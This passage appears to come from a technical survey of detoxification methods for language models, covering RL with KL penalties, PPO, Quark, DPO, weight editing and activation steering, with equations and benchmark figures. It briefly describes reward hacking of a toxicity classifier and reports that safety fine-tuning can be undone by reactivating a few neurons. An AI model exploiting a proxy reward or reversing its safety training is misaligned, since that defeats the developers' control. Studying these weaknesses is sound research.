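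Filters that act only on the next token have the most trouble with toxic prompts, because once a prompt has set up an insult, they can only force a change of subject. Kwak and colleagues report that GPT-2's perplexity on toxic prompts rose from 59 to 96 with DExperts, 160 with ADLM and 201 with GeDi. They attribute ADLM's increase mostly to incoherent text produced to avoid toxicity. The perfect filter would also raise perplexity on these prompts, but the increase would depend on how many acceptable continuations exist, not on how late the guide detects the problem.

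Apart from the GPT-3 runs with DExperts, these results come from models with at most 8 billion parameters, released between 2019 and 2024. Larger models may need less filtering, and their toxic output may depend less on the swear words that simple guides catch.

A service that streams its replies can also run a classifier beside the model instead of changing the token probabilities. The classifier scores the text so far after every token or every few tokens, and the program cuts off the reply when the score crosses a threshold. This needs no logits and works with any model, but repeated checks increase the chance of a false alarm. If the classifier wrongly flags one token in 10,000, independently each time, it interrupts about 10% of harmless replies that are 1,000 tokens long. A higher threshold reduces the interruptions but lets more of a toxic reply reach the reader before the cut-off.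 Holding back the last few dozen tokens until the classifier has seen what follows them helps with both problems but delays the reply.

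## Fine-tuning the weights with reinforcement learning or preferences

Fine-tuning changes the model's weights during training so that it writes less toxic text without a filter. A decoding-time filter instead corrects the probabilities at every token as the model generates text. Both methods can be used to target almost the same distribution over texts.

### The objective and its optimum

In reinforcement learning the model writes texts, a program scores each one, and training changes the weights so that high-scoring texts become more likely. The score is the reward, $r(x)$. With $p$ for the original model and $\pi$ for the model in training, the usual objective is to maximise

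$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim \pi}[r(x)] - \beta\, \text{KL}(\pi \,\|\, p).$$

The first term is the average reward, and $\beta$ sets how strongly the second term penalizes moving away from the original model. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, explain why this penalty is necessary. Without it, an optimal model puts all its probability on the highest-scoring text, or divides it in any way among texts tied for the top score. For example, if every non-toxic text earns a reward of 1, a model that answers every prompt with "Thank you" is optimal.

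With the penalty there is exactly one solution. Writing the KL divergence as the average of $\ln(\pi/p)$ and collecting terms gives

$$J(\pi) = -\beta\,\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\pi}\!\left[\ln\frac{\pi(x)}{p(x)\,e^{r(x)/\beta}}\right] = -\beta\,\text{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*) + \beta \ln Z,$$

$$\pi^*(x) = \frac{1}{Z}\,p(x)\,e^{r(x)/\beta}, \qquad Z = \sum_x p(x)\,e^{r(x)/\beta}.$$

The constant $Z$ does not depend on $\pi$, and the KL divergence is zero only when $\pi = \pi^*$, so $\pi^*$ is the optimum. (*Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026), a paper on training agents, gives the same proof.) Korbak and his co-authors interpret the formula as Bayes' rule, with the original model as the prior and $e^{r(x)/\beta}$ as the evidence.

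Suppose the reward is 1 for non-toxic text and 0 for toxic text. The formula then multiplies the probability of every non-toxic text by $e^{1/\beta}$, leaves that of every toxic text alone, and rescales. If the original model writes toxic text with probability $t$, the optimum does so with probability

$$t^* = \frac{t}{t + (1-t)\,e^{1/\beta}}.$$

For $t = 10\%$, this gives a toxic share of about 1.5% at $\beta = 0.5$ and 0.2% at $\beta = 0.25$. As $\beta$ approaches zero, the toxic share vanishes and the non-toxic texts keep their relative proportions, so the limit is the filtered distribution. The KL divergence from the original model is 0.06 nats at $\beta = 0.5$ and 0.095 at $\beta = 0.25$, and it approaches the filter's value of 0.105. Korbak and colleagues make the same connection for a ban on curse words, although their text reverses the definition of the ban.

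Prompts that usually lead to toxic text need a much smaller $\beta$. At a given $\beta$, the formula divides the odds of toxicity by the same factor for every prompt, so if 90% of continuations are toxic before fine-tuning, 55% are still toxic at the optimum for $\beta = 0.5$ and 14% for $\beta = 0.25$.

Most classifiers return a graded score, which changes the target. With a reward of 1 minus the toxicity score and $\beta = 0.1$, the probability of a text scoring 0.05 rises by a factor of $e^2 \approx 7.4$ relative to that of a text scoring 0.25, although both are well below the usual threshold of 0.5. Like best-of-$n$ sampling, such training keeps favouring the lowest-scoring text even when no text is above the threshold. Reward-augmented decoding applies the same exponential formula one token at a time, with its strength parameter in place of $1/\beta$.

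All this describes the optimal model, $\pi^*$. Training stops after a limited number of steps and may end some distance from $\pi^*$, so a disappointing result can mean that the reward was badly chosen or that training approximated $\pi^*$ poorly.

### PPO with a classifier as the reward

Sampling a token is a discrete choice, so backpropagation cannot carry gradients from the score of a finished text through the sampled tokens to the weights. The standard solution is proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a general reinforcement-learning algorithm. For chat models, the reward usually comes from a reward model trained on human judgements of which of two answers is better. For detoxification, a toxicity classifier can provide the reward instead.

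1. The current model writes a continuation $y$ for each prompt $x$ in a batch.
2. The classifier scores each continuation.
3. The program subtracts $\beta \ln\big(\pi(y \mid x)/p(y \mid x)\big)$ from the score. Averaged over many texts, this is the KL penalty.
4. A second network, the value model, estimates what reward to expect from the text so far. The advantage $A$ measures how much better or worse the outcome was.
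5. The program changes the weights to increase
$$\min\big(\rho A,\ \text{clip}(\rho,\, 1-\epsilon,\, 1+\epsilon)\,A\big),$$
where $\rho$ is a token's new probability divided by its old one. With $\epsilon = 0.2$, making a good token more than 20% likelier earns nothing further in this round, which keeps each update small.

*Quark* (Lu, Welleck and colleagues, 2022) applied PPO to GPT-2 Large, using 85,000 training prompts from RTP and Perspective scores as the reward. On 10,000 non-toxic test prompts, expected maximum toxicity fell from 0.53 to 0.22 and toxicity probability from 52% to 4.4%, while perplexity rose from 11.3 to 14.3. The figures for the unmodified model come from a 2021 paper that used an older version of Perspective, which probably makes the improvement look larger than it was.

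PPO has a reputation for being laborious. It keeps several networks in memory, and Lu and colleagues point out that the value model often doubles the number of parameters to train. It also has several settings to tune, such as $\epsilon$.

### Quark

Lu and colleagues' method, Quark, uses ordinary next-token training instead of the value model and clipping. It sorts the model's own texts into levels of toxicity and trains the model to distinguish between the levels.

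1. The model continues each training prompt, Perspective scores the results, and the program stores them in a pool.
2. The program sorts the pool by score and divides it into five equal groups. Each group $k$ gets its own marker, a new token $c_k$.
3. The model trains on texts from all the groups, with the group's marker in front of the prompt. The program maximises the average of
$$\ln \pi(y \mid x, c_k) - \beta \sum_i \text{KL}\big(p(\cdot \mid x, y_{<i})\,\|\,\pi(\cdot \mid x, y_{<i}, c_k)\big).$$
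4. The model writes new continuations with the marker of the least toxic group, the program adds them to the pool, and the process returns to step 2.

After training, the user always puts the marker of the least toxic group in front of the prompt. The model can still imitate the toxic groups if given their markers, but a publisher can delete those markers before releasing it. Quark's KL term runs in the opposite direction from the one in $J(\pi)$, so the exponential formula only roughly describes the model Quark produces.

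Quark did slightly better than PPO, with an expected maximum toxicity of 0.20, a toxicity probability of 3.5% and a perplexity of 12.5. On prompts for short stories, which were not in the training data for either method, toxicity probability was 1.8% for Quark and 4.8% for PPO. Training took about 100 GPU hours.

Perspective both supplied the reward and scored the results in these tests, so the human ratings are a useful independent check. Raters compared pairs of continuations of the RTP prompts. They found Quark's text less toxic than unmodified GPT-2's in 21% of comparisons and more toxic in 7%. They saw no difference overall between Quark and PPO, rating each less toxic than the other in 12% of comparisons. They also saw no difference between Quark and a supervised baseline whose toxicity probability was ten times as high. But the raters read only a couple of continuations per prompt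 instead of 25, so they would have missed most of the rare toxic ones.

### Direct preference optimisation

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) pursues the same objective without a separate reward model and without sampling new text during training. It needs pairs of continuations of the same prompt, a preferred one $y^+$ and a dispreferred one $y^-$. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, begin by solving the formula for the optimum for the reward:

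$$r(x,y) = \beta \ln \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{p(y \mid x)} + \beta \ln Z(x).$$

They then assume that people prefer $y^+$ with probability $\sigma\big(r(x,y^+) - r(x,y^-)\big)$, where $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$. This is the Bradley–Terry model, a standard model of pairwise choice. Only the difference between the two rewards matters, so the intractable term $Z(x)$ cancels. What remains is a loss that a program can compute from the probabilities of the two texts:

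$$\mathcal{L} = -\ln \sigma\!\left(\beta \ln \frac{\pi(y^+ \mid x)}{p(y^+ \mid x)} - \beta \ln \frac{\pi(y^- \mid x)}{p(y^- \mid x)}\right).$$

Before training, both ratios are 1 and the loss is $\ln 2 \approx 0.69$. If training makes the non-toxic text twice as likely and the toxic text a hundred times less likely, the loss at $\beta = 0.1$ falls to 0.46. Each training step makes $y^+$ more likely and $y^-$ less likely, with more weight on pairs that the model still ranks wrongly. In tests by Rafailov and colleagues, a version without this weighting could cause the model to produce degenerate text.

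If the non-toxic text is preferred in every DPO training pair, the loss keeps falling as the model makes that text more likely relative to the toxic one. The loss therefore has no minimum at any finite distance from the original model, and in practice the choice of when to stop training limits how far the model moves at least as much as $\beta$ does.

Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, built 24,576 pairs of continuations to detoxify GPT-2 Medium. For each prompt from Wikipedia, GPT-2 wrote a normal continuation and, when steered by PPLM, a toxic one. Because both texts come from the same model, they differ mainly in toxicity rather than style. Training converged after about 6,000 pairs. On 1,199 "challenging" RTP prompts, the Perspective score fell from 0.45 to 0.21, while perplexity on Wikipedia text rose from 21.7 to 23.3.

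### Low-rank adapters

Fine-tuning all the weights of a large model takes a great deal of memory. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) freezes each weight matrix $W$ and trains only a correction,

$$W' = W + BA,$$

where $B$ has $r$ columns and $A$ has $r$ rows. For a matrix of 4,096 by 4,096 numbers and $r = 64$, the correction has about 524,000 numbers instead of 16.8 million, or 3%. LoRA says nothing about the objective and works with PPO, DPO or supervised training. After training, the developer can add $BA$ to $W$ once, and the model then runs exactly as fast as before. Alternatively, the developer can keep several adapters for one base model and switch between them.

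### Two kinds of training that comparisons use as stand-ins

Supervised fine-tuning trains the model to predict approved texts but doesn't show it toxic texts to avoid. It removes much less toxicity than reinforcement learning. In the comparison by Lu and colleagues, extra training on non-toxic web text left toxicity probability at 36%.

Instruction tuning has a broader aim than reducing toxicity. Developers typically combine supervised examples with reinforcement learning or DPO, and the preferences reward helpfulness, accuracy and tone as well as politeness, so the effect of instruction tuning on toxicity is partly a by-product. In many papers, the fine-tuned baseline for steering or filtering is an instruction-tuned chat model. This comparison shows how the method does against a typical product, but a model trained directly against a toxicity score could well do better than the chat model.

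### What DPO changes inside the model

Lee and colleagues asked whether DPO removes the model's capacity for toxic text or only keeps it from being used. They looked at the MLPs (multilayer perceptrons), the parts of each layer that process every token's activation separately. An MLP adds up the contributions of thousands of neurons:

$$\text{MLP}(x) = \sum_i m_i v_i, \qquad m_i = g(k_i \cdot x).$$

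Each neuron compares the incoming activation $x$ with its key vector $k_i$. The function $g$ turns the result into a strength $m_i$, and the neuron adds its value vector $v_i$, scaled by $m_i$, to the activation. To find neurons that promote toxic words, Lee and colleagues fitted a linear probe on labelled comments and picked the value vectors closest in direction to the probe. Several of these vectors raise the logits of swear words.

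DPO left those vectors in place, and every set of weights had a cosine similarity of more than 0.99 with its original version. But thousands of tiny changes in the earlier layers added up to a consistent shift in the activations, which no longer matched the keys of the toxic neurons. When Lee and colleagues multiplied just seven of those keys by 10, the toxicity score returned to 0.46, its level before training, without any loss of fluency.

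Yang, Sondej and colleagues (2024), in *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?*, tested how much of DPO's effect comes from changes to the most toxic neurons. In GPT-2 Medium and three larger models, they set the activations of the 256 most toxic neurons to their average values after DPO and left everything else unchanged. This reproduced 24% of DPO's effect in GPT-2 Medium, but only 16% in Mistral 7B, 3% in Llama 3.1 8B and 2.5% in Gemma 2 2B.

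The rest of the reduction in toxicity comes from small changes across the network. After DPO, slightly more than half of all neurons pushed the activation less towards toxicity, and the others pushed it more. Yang and colleagues sorted the neurons that pushed less into four groups, by whether the value vector points towards or away from toxicity and whether the neuron's strength is normally positive or negative. Copying the post-DPO strengths of all four groups into the original model lowered toxicity more than DPO did in GPT-2 and Mistral, and slightly less in Llama and Gemma.

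The two studies' findings can be reconciled. Reactivating a few toxic neurons restores toxicity, although suppressing those same neurons is not enough to remove it. In both accounts, the capacity for toxic text survives DPO, so someone with the weights can easily make the model toxic again.

Yang and colleagues also turned their finding into a steering method. They took the 55% of neurons most aligned with a toxicity probe and changed each one's strength by 1% in the less toxic direction, without any DPO training. This reduced toxicity at least as much as DPO did in all four models. However, the text drifted further from the original. In Llama, its word overlap (F1) with real Wikipedia continuations was 0.196, compared with 0.221 with DPO.

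Studies of preference training in general also suggest that widely spread weight changes can have a simple effect. According to *Tangent Space Fine-Tuning for Directional Preference Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026), DPO distributes its weight changes fairly evenly over the layers. But in *Alignment is Localized* (2025), researchers reproduced nearly the full effect of preference tuning by copying four components of a single layer's activations into the base model. These components accounted for about 15% of the activations' variance.

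### ProFS: editing the weights without training

If toxicity occupies only a few directions, a developer might delete them from the weights. *Model Editing as a Robust and Denoised variant of DPO* (Uppaal, He and colleagues, 2024) does this with ProFS (Projection Filter for Subspaces), which needs pairs of toxic and non-toxic sentences but no gradients. ProFS applies three steps to each layer from the middle of the model upwards.

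1. Run both sentences of each pair through the model, subtract the non-toxic activation from the toxic one, and stack the differences as the rows of a matrix. Then remove from every row its component along $\mu$, the average non-toxic activation.
2. Use singular value decomposition, which finds the directions that account for most of the variation in a matrix, and keep the top few, $v_1, \dots, v_k$. Uppaal and colleagues used two directions for GPT-2 Medium and ten for larger models.
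3. Replace the MLP's output weights $W$ by
$$W' = \Big(I - \sum_{j=1}^{k} v_j v_j^\top\Big) W,$$
so that the MLP can no longer write anything along those directions.

Removing $\mu$ in step 1 protects a direction the model needs for common words and punctuation. Without this removal, toxicity on the challenging RTP prompts fell to 10%, but perplexity tripled and the output was nonsense.

With 500 pairs, ProFS lowered the toxicity of GPT-2 Medium from 48% to 27% and raised perplexity from 29.7 to 32.5. DPO with 2,000 pairs lowered toxicity only to 36%, with almost no change in perplexity. This comparison favours ProFS because DPO improves with more data. Yang and colleagues, who used the full set of 24,576 pairs and the same classifier, found that DPO cut GPT-2 Medium's toxicity by 61%, compared with 44% for ProFS. ProFS is the better choice when pairs are scarce.

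ProFS also tolerates wrong labels, and results barely changed when half of them were wrong. Swapping the toxic and non-toxic sentences in a pair only reverses the sign of one row, which does not affect the directions in step 2. This insensitivity to sign is also a limitation, because the projection deletes the whole axis, including whatever the model writes at its polite end. Uppaal and colleagues warn that choosing the directions poorly can seriously damage the model's other abilities.

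ProFS's developers describe it as a "denoised" version of a single DPO step. In a simplified model, the first DPO gradient averages the differences between toxic and non-toxic examples, and the noise in that average shrinks only slowly as the number of pairs grows. ProFS applies singular value decomposition to the same differences, which extracts their common directions more efficiently. The argument covers only the first step and does not show that a full DPO run gives the same result as ProFS.

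### Are weight updates and activation shifts the same thing?

DPO works by shifting activations, and ProFS uses activations to edit weights. Papers from 2026 address how far interventions on weights and on activations are interchangeable.

For a single linear layer the answer is simple. Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Why Steering Works*, write the layer as $Wh + b$, where $h$ is the incoming activation and $b$ a constant vector called the bias. The change in the layer's output is then

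$$\Delta W\,h + \Delta b \ \text{ for fine-tuning}, \qquad BA\,h \ \text{ for LoRA}, \qquad \Delta b \ \text{ for a fixed steering vector}.$$

Adding the same steering vector at every token is therefore exactly equivalent to changing a bias, so a developer can store the vector in the weights. Fine-tuning and LoRA are more flexible because the shift they produce depends on $h$.

Xu and colleagues varied the strength of all three interventions in Gemma 2 9B and Qwen2.5 7B and found similarly shaped curves. The models' preference for the desired kind of text first rose in proportion to the strength, then levelled off. Their ability to answer coherently and relevantly was best near zero strength and declined in either direction. Xu and colleagues suggest that strong interventions push activations out of the region that the later layers learned to handle. They tested traits such as power-seeking,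 not toxicity.

*MetaSteer* (2026) makes a related argument about DPO. If the two continuations are single tokens with output embeddings $e_+$ and $e_-$, the gap between their log-probabilities is $h \cdot (e_+ - e_-)$, where $h$ is the last activation. The gradient with respect to $h$ points along $e_+ - e_-$ whatever the prompt, so to a first approximation DPO adds a multiple of one fixed direction to $h$. Real training uses many pairs of multi-token continuations, so there is no single direction to follow. In the tests by Yang and colleagues, subtracting one toxicity direction at the last layer reduced toxicity less than DPO did in all four models.

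Adila, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Weight Updates as Activation Shifts*, examine the MLPs of current models, which compute

$$W_d\, m, \qquad m = \phi(W_g h) \odot W_u h,$$

where $\odot$ multiplies two vectors entry by entry. For small changes, altering $W_g$ and $W_u$ has effects of the same form as shifting $h$ before the MLP. A change in $W_d$ adds a further term, $\Delta W_d\, m$, which such a shift cannot supply. Steering after the MLP can. Steering at the end of the whole layer reaches further still, because the output there also includes what the layer passes on directly and what attention contributes.

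Adila and colleagues trained input-dependent shifts at the end of each layer and came within 0.2% to 0.9% of the accuracy of full fine-tuning, with 0.04% as many trained parameters. They tested on benchmarks with right and wrong answers, so the result does not establish that steering matches reinforcement learning at detoxification.

The equivalence also has a theoretical limit. A layer outputs $x + F(x)$, its input plus a computed part. Fine-tuning only the MLP's output weights changes $F(x)$ but not $x$, while steering at the end of the layer changes their sum. For example, suppose a one-dimensional layer with $F(x) = \max(x, 0)$ must output $|x|$, which equals $-x + 2F(x)$. Fine-tuning gives $x + aF(x)$, which is still $x$ for every negative input. Linear steering gives $b\,(x + F(x))$, which is $2bx$ for positive inputs and $bx$ for negative ones, so it cannot change the sign for negative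 inputs alone. Combining them gives $b\,(x + aF(x))$, which equals $|x|$ when $b = -1$ and $a = -2$. On benchmarks, training both together improved on the better of the two by up to 3.8%, provided that a constraint kept them from learning the same thing.

### Failures, and the case for paying in advance

Reinforcement learning optimises the classifier's score, which is a proxy for toxicity. Suppose 10% of a model's texts are toxic and the classifier misses a tenth of them. Even at the perfect optimum for a very small $\beta$, $1/91 \approx 1.1\%$ of texts are still toxic, all of which the classifier misses. With a graded reward, training can even make hostile texts more common if they score as less toxic than ordinary harmless ones. The KL penalty limits this exploitation but does not prevent it. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) cites a finding that, at the same distance from the original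 model, an explicit penalty increased the proxy reward but not what the proxy was meant to measure. Training also carries any bias in the classifier into the weights, as Lu and colleagues acknowledge for Quark, which they trained with Perspective scores.

Training can also make the model's output less varied. When Lu and colleagues trained Quark on only the least toxic group instead of all five, expected maximum toxicity fell from 0.19 to 0.12, but variety (distinct-2) dropped from 0.79 to 0.43 and perplexity rose from 12.7 to 21.9. Removing the KL term from Quark barely changed toxicity or variety, and perplexity rose only to 13.3.

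Weng and colleagues also object that PPO, DPO and Quark need resource-intensive retraining for every new attribute, whereas their own filter needs only new word weights. Adapters reduce the resources needed for retraining but do not avoid it. For example, the DPO baseline in *From Value Conditioning to Behavioral Shift* (2025) required a separate LoRA adapter for each value the researchers wanted to change.

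A fine-tuned model runs at the speed of the original, without a guide model, a probe or access to activations, and it works in any software that can run the base model. Quark adds one token to the prompt, and ProFS and merged LoRA adapters add nothing. Whether fine-tuning saves compute overall depends on how much text the model will generate under one policy. Quark took 100 GPU hours to train, and a filter with 10% overhead would add the same time over 1,000 GPU hours of generation. DExperts, which took 6.7 times as long as the plain model, would add that much over about 18 hours.

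## Steering with a shift or map fixed in advance

In GPT-2, DPO works largely by shifting activations away from the neurons that promote toxic words. Activation steering shifts activations directly, without training the weights. In its simplest forms, a developer computes a correction once, from as few as two example texts, and applies it to everything the model writes. This takes little compute, but it also alters texts that would not have become toxic.

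### Why a direction can stand for toxicity

Steering assumes that adding a fixed vector to an activation changes one property of the text and little else. The basis for this is the linear representation hypothesis. As the survey *Beyond the Black Box* (2026) states it, language models encode high-level concepts as linear directions in activation space. *The Lattice Representation Hypothesis of Large Language Models* (2026) gives a definition for yes-or-no attributes. With $h$ for an activation and $m = 1$ for text that has the attribute, a vector $v$ can represent the attribute only if, for positive $\alpha$,

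$$P(m = 1 \mid h + \alpha v) > P(m = 1 \mid h).$$

If toxicity has such a direction, subtracting a multiple of it should make toxic text less likely.

A fixed shift could work at the last layer because each token's logit is $h \cdot \gamma$, where $h$ is the hidden state and $\gamma$ is the token's output embedding. Adding a vector $\delta$ to $h$ therefore changes the log-odds between two tokens by the same amount whatever the text so far. If $\delta$ lowers the logit of "idiot" by 2 and leaves those of "friend" and "genius" unchanged, the three words' probabilities go from 31%, 51% and 19% to 6%, 69% and 25%. A shift at an earlier layer passes through non-linear layers first, so its effect can vary with the context.

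*Beyond the Black Box* reports that linear probes can recover places, dates and the truth of statements from a model's activations. Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023) found in *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition* that activations for answers with and without a behaviour such as refusal form separate clusters from about a third of the way through the layers. In Llama 2 7B Chat, the clusters for refusal appeared suddenly between layers 9 and 10. But a probe can detect a property that doesn't affect what the model writes. Intervening on activations is a stronger test than reading them, as Turner, Thiergart and colleagues (2023) argue in *Activation Addition*.

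The most useful control experiment on toxicity is in *Whispering Experts* (Suau, Delobelle and colleagues, 2024). The paper halved the output of the neurons that best distinguish toxic from non-toxic sentences in MPT-7B, a base model. Toxicity fell by a factor of up to 2.3, and perplexity rose by 0.92. Damping random sets of the same number of neurons raised perplexity but left toxicity almost unchanged.

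None of this shows that toxicity lies along a single direction. In *Inference-Time Intervention*, Li, Patel and colleagues (2023) trained a probe for truthfulness and then a second one at right angles to the first. The second still did better than chance, so truthfulness involves more than one direction. ProFS uses two to ten directions for toxicity, which suggests the same is true of toxicity.

Directions for different concepts also overlap. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026) proves that the number of linearly stored features can grow exponentially with the number of neurons, so they cannot all be perpendicular. Two random directions in a space of 1,600 dimensions, the size of GPT-2 XL's activations, typically have a cosine of about 0.025, positive or negative. A long shift along the toxicity direction therefore moves many other features slightly, which *Visualizing LLM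 Latent Space Geometry Through Dimensionality Reduction* (2025) calls interference.

The length of a shift depends partly on the choice of coordinates. Stretching every last-layer activation by a matrix $A$ and every output embedding by $A^{-\top}$ leaves all logits the same, because $(Ah) \cdot (A^{-\top}\gamma) = h \cdot \gamma$, but it changes angles and distances. The smallest shift that removes toxicity in one set of coordinates may therefore not be the smallest in another. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) describes the linear representation hypothesis as a family of hypotheses that differ in which representations they treat as the same.

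### From one prompt pair to an average over many

Activation Addition (ActAdd) needs two short prompts, $p^+$ with the desired property and $p^-$ with its opposite, such as "Love" and "Hate". The program pads them to the same number of tokens, runs both through the model and records their activations at one layer. It then adds the difference to the activations of the user's prompt, starting at the first token:

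$$h_i \leftarrow h_i + c\,(h_i^{+} - h_i^{-}).$$

The change affects later tokens through attention, the part of each layer that passes information from earlier tokens to later ones. Turner and colleagues typically used strengths $c$ between 3 and 15 and found that middle layers work best. With the love–hate vector, a model continued "I hate you because" with a declaration of love.

ActAdd has a small effect on toxicity. Turner and colleagues sampled 1,000 RTP prompts and report that the Perspective score fell from 0.134 to 0.112 for OPT 6.7B and from 0.114 to 0.108 for Llama 3 8B. OPT's perplexity rose from 8.9 to 13.8. They rank steered OPT ahead of FUDGE, which scored 0.128, but they took some of the other methods' scores from a 2023 paper, and a different version of Perspective could easily account for a gap of this size. Rodríguez, Blaas and colleagues (2024), in *Controlling Language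 and Diffusion Models by Transporting Activations*, scored all methods with the same RoBERTa classifier and found almost no benefit from ActAdd, which lowered the share of toxic continuations from 4.2% to 4.0% for Gemma 2 2B and from 5.8% to 5.6% for Llama 3 8B.

One likely reason is that two prompts differ in many ways besides the intended one. Contrastive activation addition (CAA) averages over hundreds of pairs, so accidental differences tend to cancel. If they are independent, averaging 100 pairs reduces them to a tenth. Panickssery and colleagues use multiple-choice questions, each followed once by the letter of the answer that shows the behaviour, $c^+$, and once by the other letter, $c^-$. They record the activation $a$ at the letter and compute

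$$v = \frac{1}{|D|} \sum_{(p,\,c^+,\,c^-) \in D} \big[a(p, c^+) - a(p, c^-)\big].$$

During generation, the program adds a multiple of $v$ to one layer's activations at every token after the user's prompt. For Llama 2 7B Chat, the 13th layer worked best. Computing a vector took less than five minutes on one GPU.

The original tests covered seven behaviours, including refusal and hallucination, but not toxicity. Most responded as expected. In the 13B model, for instance, the average probability of the hallucinated answer was 0.42 with the vector subtracted, 0.54 without steering and 0.78 with the vector added. The sycophancy score, however, fell slightly whether the vector was added or subtracted.

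Rodríguez and colleagues (2025) applied CAA to toxicity using 32 toxic and 32 non-toxic sentences, and found no useful setting for Gemma 2 2B. The toxic share of RTP continuations was 4.9% with the middle layer steered, compared with 4.0% without steering. Steering all layers lowered it to 0.8%, but MMLU accuracy dropped from 53% to 27%, close to the 25% expected from guessing.

### Probes on attention heads

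Each attention layer consists of several heads, which gather different information from earlier tokens. Inference-time intervention (ITI) steers only some of them. Li and colleagues built it to make answers more truthful, but it works with any labelled texts. They fit a probe $\sigma(\theta \cdot x)$ to the output $x$ of every head at the last token of each text, where $\sigma$ is the logistic function. They then rank the heads by the probe's accuracy on held-out texts and select the best $K$. In LLaMA 7B the best head reached 83%, while many were no better than chance. During generation, the program shifts the output of each selected head at every step:

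$$x \leftarrow x + \alpha\, s\, \theta.$$

Here $\theta$ is the probe's unit normal vector, perpendicular to the boundary between the two classes, and $s$ is the standard deviation of the head's activations along $\theta$. Including $s$ gives $\alpha$ the same meaning for every head.

This is a gradient step without backpropagation. The gradient of the probe's log-probability is

$$\nabla_x \ln \sigma(\theta \cdot x) = \big(1 - \sigma(\theta \cdot x)\big)\,\theta,$$

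which points along $\theta$ for every $x$. PPLM has to recompute its gradient at each token, whereas ITI can fix the direction in advance.

A direction that works well for detecting toxicity may work poorly for removing it. Suppose activations have two coordinates, each with variance 1 and correlated at 0.8, and the class means differ only in the first. The best boundary between the classes then has a normal proportional to $(1, -0.8)$, because the second coordinate helps cancel noise in the first. Shifting activations along this normal also changes the second coordinate, which toxicity doesn't affect. Shifting along the difference between the class means avoids this, and Li and colleagues also tested that method.

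Rodríguez and colleagues' 2024 tests show that probe normals can work well for toxicity. ITI lowered the toxic share from 4.2% to 0.7% for Gemma 2 2B and from 5.8% to 1.6% for Llama 3 8B. But results depended heavily on the choice of layers and the strength, which worked best at 8 for Gemma and 3 for Llama.

DeStein, by Li, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *DESTEIN*, uses mean differences for the direction and probes only for the strength.

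1. GPT-2 Large writes 10,000 texts without a prompt, and Perspective identifies the 500 most toxic.
2. GPT-4 rewrites each of these in a respectful tone with the same meaning.
3. The program discards pairs whose texts differ greatly in likelihood, since these could differ in fluency as well as toxicity. It adds a generic toxic or non-toxic cue to each remaining text.
4. For each head, it computes the mean difference $z$ (non-toxic minus toxic) over a random sample of pairs, and the accuracy $a$ of a linear probe.
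5. During generation it replaces the head's output $h$ by $h + a\,\alpha\,z$.

The weighting by accuracy favors informative heads only mildly. A probe that guesses has an accuracy of 0.5, so a head that carries no information about toxicity still gets more than half the weight of a head whose probe has an accuracy of 0.9.

On RTP prompts, DeStein lowered GPT-2 Large's expected maximum toxicity from 0.56 to 0.20 and its toxicity probability from 57% to 6%, while perplexity rose from 27 to 38. In the same tests, DExperts had an expected maximum toxicity of 0.27 and a perplexity of 74. With DeStein, expected maximum toxicity fell less in newer and larger models, from 0.54 to 0.30 for Llama 2 7B, from 0.54 to 0.35 for Llama 2 13B and from 0.62 to 0.44 for OPT 6.7B, whose perplexity doubled. Generation took 14% longer, but a developer could avoid this slowdown by storing the constant shift in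 a bias.

### Damping the neurons that detect toxicity

AurA, the method of Suau and colleagues, scales neurons down instead of adding a vector. It treats each neuron as a toxicity classifier whose score for a sentence is the neuron's highest value at any token. From 500 toxic and 2,000 non-toxic Jigsaw comments, it computes the neuron's AUC. It then multiplies the output of every neuron whose AUC is above 0.5, the value for guessing, by

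$$\alpha_m = 1 - 2\,(\text{AUC}_m - 0.5).$$

A neuron with an AUC of 0.9 keeps 20% of its output, and one with 0.55 keeps 90%. The method requires no strength tuning or gradient computation. Because the factors never change, a developer can multiply them into the weights and biases, so the model runs at its original speed.

When Suau and colleagues set all neurons with an AUC above 0.5 to zero, perplexity exceeded 1,000. AurA, which instead scales the same neurons by graded factors, raised the perplexity of MPT-7B by only 0.34.

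AurA was tested on seven base models, with 25 continuations for each of 5,000 RTP prompts, scored by the RoBERTa classifier. The overall toxicity score fell from 0.38 to 0.17 for Mistral 7B, from 0.38 to 0.18 for Falcon 7B and from 0.40 to 0.24 for Falcon 40B, but only from 0.38 to 0.29 for GPT-2 XL. The reduction was much larger on non-toxic prompts than on toxic ones. For Falcon 7B, the score fell by a factor of 3.3 on non-toxic prompts and 1.4 on toxic ones. Like AurA, the RoBERTa classifier was fitted to Jigsaw comments, so its scores may overstate the reduction, but human raters also judged AurA's continuations about half as toxic as the original model's.

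For Mistral 7B and Llama 2 7B, setting a well-chosen number of neurons to zero removed more toxicity than AurA. With Mistral, the toxicity score was 0.10 and perplexity was slightly lower than with AurA. Suau and colleagues suggest this may be because both models use a newer type of MLP. AurA's effect also depends on what its examples cover. It roughly halved toxicity when a hostile instruction preceded the prompt, but it failed against some instructions to be "unethical" or "foolish", which its examples, the Jigsaw comments, do not represent.

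### Matching distributions with an affine map

AurA pulls values towards zero whether or not zero is typical of non-toxic text. Linear-AcT, which Rodríguez and colleagues introduced in 2024, learns from examples where the values should go. For each activation value separately, it collects $n$ values $a_i$ from toxic sentences and $n$ values $b_i$ from non-toxic ones, averaging over the tokens of each sentence. It sorts both lists, pairs the smallest with the smallest and so on, and fits the map $T(z) = \omega z + \beta$ by least squares:

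$$\omega = \frac{\sum_i (a_{(i)} - m_a)(b_{(i)} - m_b)}{\sum_i (a_{(i)} - m_a)^2}, \qquad \beta = m_b - \omega\, m_a,$$

where $m_a$ and $m_b$ are the means and the bracketed indices refer to the sorted values. (The paper prints the non-toxic values in the denominator, but least squares requires the toxic ones.) Pairing by rank is what optimal transport, the theory of moving one distribution onto another at least cost, prescribes in one dimension.

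For large, normally distributed samples with spreads (standard deviations) $s_a$ and $s_b$, the slope $\omega$ is $s_b/s_a$. Suppose that toxic activations have mean 2 and spread 1, and non-toxic ones have mean 0 and spread 0.5. Then

$$T(z) = 0.5\,z - 1.$$

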